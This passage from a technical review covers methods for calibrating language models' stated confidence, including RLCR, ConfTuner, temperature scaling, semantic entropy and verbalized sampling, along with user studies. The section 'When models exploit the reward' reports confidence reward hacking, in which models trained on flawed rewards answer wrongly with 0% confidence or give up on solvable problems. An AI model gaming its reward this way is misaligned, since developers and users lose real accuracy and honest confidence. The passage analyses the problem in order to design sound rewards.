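| Qwen3-8B, maths (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*) | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

RLCR improved calibration in every test, though the ECE of 0.03 was by far the best result. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, ranging from a gain of about one point to a loss of seven. Lee and Lee, who found the seven-point loss, were comparing RLCR with their own method and so had less reason to tune it well, but a loss that large is hard to dismiss.

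The theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it describes only the best possible policy. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2+q^2=2q$ more than a wrong one. With ordinary RLVR the difference is always 1. A model that states 10% confidence on a hard problem therefore earns only 0.2 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, so it has less incentive to learn to solve such problems. This could explain some of the lost accuracy, though none of these experiments tests it directly.

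### One answer with a number attached

RLCR preserves uncertainty in the stated confidence but not in the answer distribution. The policy with the highest expected reward outputs "appendicitis, 70%" for all hundred patients and never gives kidney stone as a diagnosis. It earns 0.49 on average, while a policy that split its diagnoses 70–30, with an accurate confidence for each, would earn 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37.

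With a KL penalty, RLCR would preserve no more variety than RLVR, which rewards only correctness. The two diagnoses differ in reward by 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 under RLCR and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 under RLVR, so $\beta=0.1$ leads to the same 98–2 split as before.

The patient learns that the diagnosis has a 30% chance of being wrong, but not which other diagnoses are possible. Multi-Answer RL, described earlier, avoids this by training the model to list several answers.

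In practice, trained models still give different answers to the same question, and the confidence they state in separate samples may be inconsistent. If only one answer can be right, the confidences for all the distinct answers should total at most 100%. Damani and colleagues found totals close to 100% on HotpotQA, but above 100% on unfamiliar question sets. RLCR came closer to the ideal than RLVR. Even so, a user who asked twice could get two incompatible answers, each stated as probably right.

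### Averaging over users' tolerance for error

People differ in how much risk of error they will accept. Someone brainstorming may want any answer that could be right, while a pharmacist may want an answer only if it is almost certainly right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on this difference, following a proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

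Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least $t$. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and "I don't know" scores $2t-1$. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $2p-1$ on average, so answering scores at least as well as "I don't know" exactly when $p$ is at least $t$. With a threshold of 75%, "I don't know" scores 0.5, and an answer has to be right at least 75% of the time to match that.

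Wu and colleagues first put the threshold in the prompt and varied it at random during training. The model hardly adjusted to the threshold. It refused too often even when the prompt allowed any guess, and it was still overconfident when the prompt required certainty.

They then had the model state its confidence $q$ and compared that with the threshold afterwards. Users with thresholds up to $q$ see the answer, and the rest see "I don't know". If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward for a right answer is

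$$\int_0^q 1\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=q+(q-q^2)=1-(1-q)^2.$$

For a wrong answer, the first integral is $-q$ and the total is $-q^2$. These totals are exactly RLCR's rewards. The RLCR formula, a sum of two scores, therefore also measures how useful the stated confidence would be to a population of users with evenly spread standards.

The reward depends on how different users are weighted. Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to users who would accept almost any guess and to those who would accept almost none. When confidence is limited to a range just short of 0 and 1, this weighting produces a logarithmic penalty and a correctness reward just large enough to satisfy the condition that Damani and colleagues proved. Tan and colleagues show that any such weighting yields a reward under which a model never gains by giving a worse answer.

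Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and measured the ratio of right to wrong answers among the answers it chose to give. Averaged over all thresholds, this ratio was about 2.2 times as high as when the model answered everything, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. For GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, the factor was about 1.2. Each model is compared with its own ratio when it answered everything, so the higher factor doesn't mean that the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.

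On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the trained model's calibration error was similar to Grok-4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. But a model that gets 5% of the questions right could reach an expected calibration error of zero by stating 5% confidence every time.

### Supervised training on the same score

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary if the aim is to improve only the stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then read the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its stated confidence. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating $i$ percent and $c$ is again 1 for a right answer, the loss is

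$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}\pi_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

The expected loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it stated its confidence many times. Li and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest when the model always states the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. A model that is right two-thirds of the time should always say 67%. Li and colleagues need to know only whether each answer was right, not what confidence the model should have stated.

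The method scores all 101 confidence values at once instead of sampling one. On average, its updates move their probabilities in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the Brier score would, but with less noise. Because the loss applies only to the stated confidence, the model can't reduce the loss by learning to answer badly.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen model's ECE was 0.42 on HotpotQA, so the loss doesn't guarantee good calibration even on the dataset used for training.

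The models also learned more than which numbers to write. When the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number, the models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than models trained with two earlier methods.

### When models exploit the reward

A badly designed reward can teach a model to answer wrongly so that its low confidence is accurate. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues had produced it with a logarithmic penalty in an artificial task, where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. The model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, while a model trained with RLCR predicted correctly 34% of the time. But the logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

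Tan and colleagues also found this on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards, including RLCR and a version of it that doubles the Brier penalty. The double penalty breaks the condition for correctness, because the expected reward for an honest report is then $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA with some evidence removed, split by difficulty, and on the easiest group of DeepMath maths problems.

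| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty divided by 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

On HotpotQA, the two exploitable rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer might welcome that on questions the model would probably get wrong, and the double Brier penalty in effect rewards the model for giving up when its chance of being right is below 50%. But on DeepMath the model gave up on every problem, including those it could have learned to solve. If most of its early attempts fell below the threshold,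 it would have learned to stop trying before it could improve.

The last row shows that the logarithmic penalty is usable if the correctness reward is large enough relative to it. Dividing the penalty by 5.3 ($\ln 202$) satisfies the condition for every confidence above 1/203, or about 0.5%.

Satisfying the condition doesn't always protect accuracy. Tan and colleagues write that rewards that satisfy it gave accuracies largely similar to training on correctness alone. But one of these rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems, 20 points below training on correctness alone. Under that reward, a right answer earns 0.105 more than a wrong one when both are given with 10% confidence, about half the difference under RLCR. The weak incentive to solve hard problems may therefore lower accuracy even when the model has nothing to gain by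 answering wrongly.

Rewards that satisfy the condition can also differ in which errors they penalize more. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so when the true chance of being correct is 60%, stating 80% lowers the average reward as much as stating 40%. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one kind of error more than the other. In nearly all their tests, the models' average confidence shifted in the expected direction. A developer could use such a reward to make a medical model's remaining errors tend towards underconfidence.

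### Confidence levels that models rarely try

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only if the model sometimes states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before this kind of training, three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even among wrong answers.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but says 95% in 98 of 100 samples and 30% in the other two. Reporting 30% earns 0.42 more reward on average. But training pushes the model towards that report with a strength proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the model's current probability of reporting 30%, so the push is about 13 times weaker than if the model gave both values equally often. Rare confidence values are therefore hard to recover for the same reason as rare answers.

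After RLCR training on maths, Qwen3-8B still gave most of its answers one of a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on one maths set than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. The paper reports that discrimination did not improve during training, although its results table shows an AUROC of 0.82 on maths after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

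The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 replies per question and give each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the replies are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then select equal numbers of replies for each target, so the model trains on the whole range of confidence levels. It learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the correct ones.

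With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy rose by about two points on both. The preparation also improved calibration and discrimination for four other reinforcement learning methods.

Damani and colleagues also tried a different warm-up, in which their model learned to write better analyses of its maths solutions. Its AUROC in maths rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put a stray number in the answer field. Adding a one-sentence warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

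Lee and Lee address the remaining overconfidence by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the gap between the two confidence numbers grows. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 0.18 on maths and 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR, and the method recovered almost all the accuracy that RLCR had lost.

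Their reward no longer favours an exact report, though. If both extra penalties have a weight of $\lambda$, the best stated confidence in the answer is

$$q=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},$$

which is always below $p$ unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With $\lambda=1$ and a 60% chance of being right, the model should say 48%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps only while the model is overconfident.

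### What the trained confidence measures

A model that is calibrated on one subject may have learned to recognise its own mistakes, but it may instead have learned how often it gets that kind of question right, or it may report how strongly it favours one answer over the others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*.

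The researchers used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded a model's accuracy, defined as the probability it gave to the right option, and its consistency, defined as how concentrated its probabilities were. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an accuracy of 0 and a consistency of 1. They then trained each model, with a small added component that reads its internal activations, to predict its accuracy before answering.

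Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held-out topics. Whether the predictions matched accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84) on new kinds of arithmetic, but more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on new medical topics.

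The medical model was worst at predicting its own accuracy on questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. It stated high confidence on many of these questions and never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer.

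This suggests that confidence training may not help a model detect a firmly held false belief about an unfamiliar subject. The two kinds of uncertainty would then be linked, so if later training narrows the answer distribution without improving accuracy, a confidence estimate that follows consistency should also rise. Yax and colleagues did not test this prediction.

Their experiment also differs from RLCR in ways that could matter. Their models were trained with supervised learning and made their predictions before answering, without any reasoning, whereas an RLCR model can check a solution it has just written for mistakes. RLCR's results on unfamiliar subjects are still compatible with the same weakness, since its calibration in the main HotpotQA experiment was much better on data similar to the training data.

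### From checkable answers to open-ended text

All these rewards require checked answers, which RLHF doesn't provide. Replacing $c$ with the annotators' preference would train the model to state how likely annotators are to prefer its reply. That probability would match the model's accuracy only if annotators could tell right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M and PPO-C have the same limitation because they rely on a reward model's quality scores.

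A developer could instead train confidence on checkable questions and hope that it carries over to everything else. The results on other subjects offer some support for this, but those tests also used short answers that someone could check. If RLHF comes after this training, a reward model that penalises hedges could undo what the model has learned. None of these experiments included a later RLHF stage.

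A single confidence level can't describe a long reply in which some claims are certain and others are guesses. Models do not distinguish the two well without training. Meyer and colleagues checked 100 claims from biographies, each with a stated confidence, and found that the confidence differed only modestly between claims the evidence supported and claims it contradicted.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging a text by how well a reader can make predictions from it. A model writes a paragraph that may include phrases like "I estimate a 70% chance". A second model, standing in for the reader, uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The first model's reward depends on how much probability the second model gave to the right answer.

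For the hundred patients, the best paragraph under this approach would mention both diagnoses and their probabilities, so that the reader could predict 70–30. The approach also avoids the failure of the logarithmic penalty described above, because the question is fixed and the writer can't score better by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong. But the training questions still need known answers, and the result depends on how closely the second model's reading of the paragraph matches a person's.

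A more direct approach is to score each sentence. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which the model attaches a confidence level to every sentence. The reward applies the logarithmic penalty by comparing that confidence with a judgment of whether the sentence is true.

With such a reward, a model that can choose what to write may also change the content. Suppose a biography contains two sentences that are certainly true and a third, more informative one with a 60% chance of being true. With the logarithmic penalty alone and honest confidence, the first two sentences get 0 and the third gets −0.67 on average, so the model gets a higher reward by leaving it out. An RLCR reward for each sentence would average 1, 1 and 0.36. If training averages these over the biography, the third sentence lowers the reward from 1 to 0.79. If training adds them up, the third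 sentence raises the total from 2 to 2.36, but adding obvious facts also raises it. A reward for long texts therefore also has to measure whether the reply includes what the user needs.

Checking whether a sentence is true is also harder than checking a maths answer. If an automatic judge labels sentences as true or false, the model learns to predict those labels, including the wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues train on only the final result, so they don't have to judge each claim. Their model reasons privately, then writes a maths solution in steps and gives its confidence in each. The system highlights doubtful steps instead of deleting them, because later steps may depend on them. Among the steps not highlighted, the ratio of right to wrong steps was about 1.2 times the ratio among all steps, compared with 1.02 times for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on the final result alone can penalise a sound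 step for a later mistake. It also requires a final answer to check, which biographies and advice don't have.

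## Recovering uncertainty from a model already trained

Most people who want to know how much to trust a model's answer can't retrain the model, so they need methods that leave its weights unchanged. These methods also help show whether RLHF destroys a model's information about its own uncertainty or only hides it. If they can recover accurate confidence estimates, the information must still be there. The evidence suggests that much of it is, at least for short answers, but that some is lost.

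### Flattening the probabilities

Temperature scaling takes the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, raises each to the power $1/T$, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher temperatures flatten it. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% to the four options of a question. At $T=2.5$, the first option falls to 67.5% and each of the others rises to 10.8%.

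A developer chooses the temperature $T$ by trying values on questions with known answers. The same $T$ applies to every question, so it contains no information about which questions the model is likely to get wrong. If a single $T$ makes the probabilities accurate, the differences in confidence between questions must have come from the model.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried adjusting the temperature of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities looked badly calibrated on three evaluations, and a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on all three. The researchers call this a quick experiment and show the results only as plots. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

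Both the success and the warning fit the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In the earlier example, training with $\beta=0.1$ turned a 60–40 preference into 98–2. Training multiplied the exponent by 10, so a temperature of 10, which divides it by 10, restores exactly 60–40. If the reference model already favours one answer, or the reward depends on something other than correctness, the right temperature differs from question to question.

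Rescaling also can't change the order of the answers. If training turns a 60–40 split into 10–90, a temperature of 2.5 gives 29–71, and even an infinite temperature gives only 50–50. And rescaling can't restore a difference in confidence that training has erased. If a model gave 60% to its answer to one question and 90% to its answer to another, and training raised both to 98%, the two stay equal at any temperature.

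Temperature scaling has partly restored calibration in more recent models. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fitted a temperature to each of four open models trained with RLHF or DPO. ECE on multiple-choice questions fell by 42% to 60% but remained between 0.06 and 0.11. The same temperatures helped less on a science test outside the fitting data, where Olmo 2's error fell only from 0.133 to 0.116. One would expect this if training had sharpened some answers more than others.

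### Grouping samples by meaning

Temperature scaling needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The usual alternative is to measure how often repeated samples agree.

Different wordings make this harder, since "Meighen" and "It was Arthur Meighen" are the same answer. Semantic entropy (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore groups replies by meaning. Two replies go into the same group if a second model finds that each implies the other. The simplest version then applies the entropy formula from the first section to the groups' shares of the samples.

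The method fails if training has concentrated the answers. Suppose the model originally leaned 60–40 on one question and 90–10 on another, and training raised the odds on both to the tenth power. The first split is now 98–2, so ten samples will all agree more than 80% of the time. The second is more than three billion to one, so they will practically always agree. Ten samples will therefore usually fail to distinguish the two questions, even though the model's exact probabilities still differ enormously and a temperature of 10 would restore both original splits.

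In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Liu grouped ten samples per question by wording, all ten fell into one group on 40% of the 790 questions. The figure was 79% when Liu grouped them by numerical representations of their meaning, though this method may also merge replies that discuss the same topic but disagree. Semantic entropy is zero on every single-group question, whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5 by definition.

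Token entropy, the uncertainty at each step of writing a reply, still gave a weak signal on the 40% of questions where all the samples fell into a single group, with an AUROC of 0.603. Its AUROC was only 0.52 over all the TruthfulQA questions, but 0.724 on grade-school maths. The problem also varies greatly between models. Samples from the base version of Qwen3-14B agreed completely on 1% of questions, compared with 28.5% for its chat version. For chat versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the figures were 5.5% and 1%. Agreement between samples is therefore worth checking in models whose answers still vary.

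### Asking for a number

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models how likely their answers were to be right. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA. Their best-known finding is that stated confidence often had about half the calibration error of the models' own probabilities. However, they estimated those probabilities as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples rather than with token probabilities.

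For GPT-4, the ECE depended on how many answers the researchers asked for:

| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking the model for one guess improved calibration a lot on trivia questions but only a little on science questions, where most of the improvement came from asking for alternative answers. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for alternatives from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

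The stated numbers also improved more with rescaling. On TruthfulQA, a fitted temperature lowered the error of GPT-4's single guesses from 0.350 to 0.156, but it lowered the error of the sample shares only from 0.445 to 0.334. If an answer appears in all ten samples, its estimated probability is 100%, and no temperature can lower it because every other answer has a probability of zero.

Better calibration did not always help users tell which answers to distrust. On trivia and science, GPT-4's four-guess confidence ranked answers about as well as the sample shares did, and it was clearly better only on TruthfulQA. Some models gained less, and Claude 1's error on science questions rose from 0.216 to 0.265 when it stated a probability for one guess.

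Newer evidence is less favourable to stated numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open chat models on MMLU. In all six, stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True), the probability of the token "True" when the model judges an answer, with averages of 0.61 and 0.29 respectively. This test was harder than Tian's because the models had to judge all four options in turn, including three wrong ones, and not just their own best guess. Still, asking for a number isn't reliably better calibrated than reading a probability where one is available.

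### Whose answer it is

In the same experiments, a model's confidence in an answer depended on who seemed to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. When the answer appeared as their own, the six models were more confident in it, on average by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

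Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, because it normally picks the one it considers most likely. In the main test, however, the researchers chose the answers and attributed them to the model, so the effect may be smaller for answers a model gives freely. The wording of the question about percentages also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for part of the difference.

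Presenting the answer as the user's is an easy way to get a more cautious judgment without retraining. The table shows how much this narrowed the gap with the base models in the P(True) measurements. The last column is the ECE for the model's own answers minus the reported improvement. This calculation assumes that both experiments used the same prompt for those answers.

| Model | Base version | Chat version, own answer | Chat version, user's answer |
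|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Both Llama models recovered completely, which suggests that their overconfidence came from how the researchers asked. The Gemma models improved but stayed far worse than their base versions. Part of the improvement may be specific to this test. Three of the four options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will tend to help.

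Someone who needs a confidence estimate should separate the answer from the judgment, for example by copying the answer into a new conversation and asking whether it is correct. Researchers comparing methods should also keep the answer in the same position across methods, or they may mistake this effect for a difference between the methods.

### Asking for several answers

Variety can be hidden in a similar way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that models repeat themselves partly because annotators prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

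$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the reply and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Equally good replies therefore no longer appear in the same proportions as in the reference model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, then $\gamma=2$, and a 90–10 split between two equally good jokes becomes 99–1. Sampling at a temperature of $\gamma$ would undo this exactly if the temperature applied to whole replies. In practice, it applies to one token at a time, so raising it also makes nonsense more likely.

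To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that annotators had rated equal in correctness and checked whether the more typical reply got a higher rating for helpfulness. It did, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to judge typicality. This is good evidence that annotators favour typical text, but the preference may not be a bias, because a more typical reply may also be clearer.

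The estimate is also hard to use in the formula because it comes from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If the per-token figure is an average, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 corresponds to only 0.0057 for a 100-token reply. That gives a $\gamma$ of 1.06 at $\beta=0.1$, which is almost no sharpening, but 6.7 at $\beta=0.001$.

The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, is to prompt the model to sample five replies at random from the full distribution and give a probability for each. A model that always gives its most likely reply will tell the same joke every time it is asked for one. But when it is asked for five jokes, its most likely reply is a list of five, so the user gets variety even when the model's samples are nearly identical.

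In creative writing, the prompt made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did. The researchers also measured the diversity of poems from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at different stages of training. After DPO, the poems had 24% of the base model's semantic diversity with ordinary prompting and 67% with verbalized sampling, so much of the variety that had seemed lost was still available.

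It is less clear that asking for probabilities matters. People rated pairs of jokes for variety from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 for ordinary prompting, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes, and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the average was 2.07 with the plain request and 2.39 with verbalized sampling, and for stories, where it was 2.76 and 3.06.

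*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent test, also found little advantage in verbalized sampling. It compares the original verbalized sampling prompt with a simple request for all the answers, using questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, Llama 8B gave 92% of the correct answers with the simple request and 89% with verbalized sampling. GPT-4o gave 93% and 78%.

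### What the listed probabilities mean

There is little evidence that the listed probabilities are accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, averaged the numbers over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The two distributions were close, with a KL divergence of 0.12. But this shows only that the probabilities match word frequencies, not that they are calibrated in the usual sense, because "California" isn't a more correct example of a state than "Wyoming".

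The stated probability of a story can't be literal, since any particular story has almost no chance of appearing word for word. The numbers do have some effect as instructions, because replies became more varied when the prompt lowered the threshold that their probabilities had to fall below.

The prompt is also wrong for factual questions, because it asks how likely the model is to give each reply, not how likely the reply is to be right. Tian's prompt for four guesses looks very similar but asks for the probability that each is correct, and the researchers checked those probabilities against accuracy. For questions on which people disagree, neither prompt replaces comparing the model's shares with a survey. The closest test to this in Zhang and colleagues' paper had models play people deciding how much to donate to charity. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that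 of real participants, but this tested the models' choices, not their stated probabilities.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

When prompts and temperatures aren't enough, a developer can briefly retrain the finished model. In calibration-aware fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues trained the four models from their temperature experiment on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using only the correct answer letter as the target. They argue that preference training teaches a model to favour one option too strongly, even when that option is wrong, and that learning more about the subject counteracts this.

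On questions similar to the training data, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, much lower than with temperature scaling. Accuracy rose slightly, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of chat quality. But on the science test from outside the training data, temperature scaling did as well or better for two of the four models. The method also teaches the models new answers, so its success doesn't show that the information about uncertainty was already in the models.

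A second version also trains on the text of the questions. It raised accuracy on similar questions far more, from 62% to 83% for the Tülu model, but left a higher calibration error of 0.09. Xiao and colleagues explain this by separating calibratable from non-calibratable models at a threshold, the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. They argue that only models below the threshold can become calibrated without losing accuracy.

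The second half of that claim is true by definition, because no perfectly calibrated model can be more accurate than the most accurate one. That doesn't show that any real model is above the threshold, and a simple correction suggests that none has to be. Suppose a model is right 83% of the time when it picks option C. Whenever it picks C, a developer could replace its probabilities with 83% for C and, for each of the other three letters, the observed rate at which that letter was the right answer. The developer could do the same for when the model picks A, B or D. If each chosen letter is right more often than any alternative, the model's choices and accuracy stay the same, and its calibration error on similar questions is zero apart from sampling error.

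The boundary therefore describes only what a given network reaches with a given kind of training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where the threshold lies for any architecture. The correction reduces discrimination but not accuracy, since every answer of C would come with the same confidence. Developers would therefore also have to measure discrimination to find out how much of a model's uncertainty a repair has recovered.

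## What users and developers gain and lose when doubt is shown

Users often judge AI answers to be more reliable than they are. UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment in which people read a model's default answers to exam questions and consistently overestimated the chance that each was right. A model that expressed its doubt could correct this if people noticed the doubt and acted on it.

Developers may still have reasons to hide a model's doubt. People may prefer a decisive reply to a doubtful one. A model that declines to answer gives some users no help, and a cautious model will rank below one that guesses on a test that gives no credit for doubt. How much a developer loses depends largely on whether the model hedges, declines or gives a numerical confidence level.

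### First impressions

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested displayed confidence on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Several of the researchers worked at Meta at the time. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chat about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others. Some screenshots had no indicator and some had only source icons. The rest showed high or low confidence with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence combined with source icons.

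Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence replies at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62, so the confidence signal affected their judgment as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. Their ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator, so displaying confidence seems to do little to reduce a chatbot's popularity.

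The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer affected trust. An indicator predicts whether an answer is right, so it adds nothing once the reader knows. It can still be useful in everyday use, where people often have to act before they find out, if they ever do.

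Trust fell more on average after a high-confidence reply than after a low-confidence one (0.57 points versus 0.41). Warren and colleagues see this harsher reaction to confident errors as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. But people who saw high confidence also tended to start with more trust. If both groups ended up at about the same level, the larger fall would reflect only the high-confidence group's higher starting trust.

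The experiment probably understates the effect of a good indicator, because participants saw one screenshot and had no decision to make. Some of the low-confidence wording was also implausible, such as the warning that "there may be disagreement in the math world" about dividing a force by a mass.

People also disagree about what a confidence level means. In interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29, some read a percentage as the chance that the reply was right, while others read it as the share of the reply that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Someone who takes "85%" to mean the answer has been checked has less reason to check it than someone who sees a 15% chance of error, so even a perfectly calibrated number can mislead.

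In a survey of 1,000 users by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking a reply. Most people looked for other information online or read the sources.

### From ratings to decisions

Hedges matter more when people have to make a decision. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, people relied on hedged answers far less often than on plain ones. But they saw only the opening words of each answer, so they had little besides the hedge to judge by.

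*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a task where people accepted or rejected moves suggested by an AI system. Hedged wording lowered the system's apparent confidence by 27.3 points and people's acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, though the second result was only just significant (p = 0.049). Among unhedged advice, a "Described" form reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21.2 percentage points compared with a "Generic" form. The described advice sounded no less confident, and people became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. Changing the content of advice can therefore reduce acceptance of wrong moves about as much as adding a hedge.

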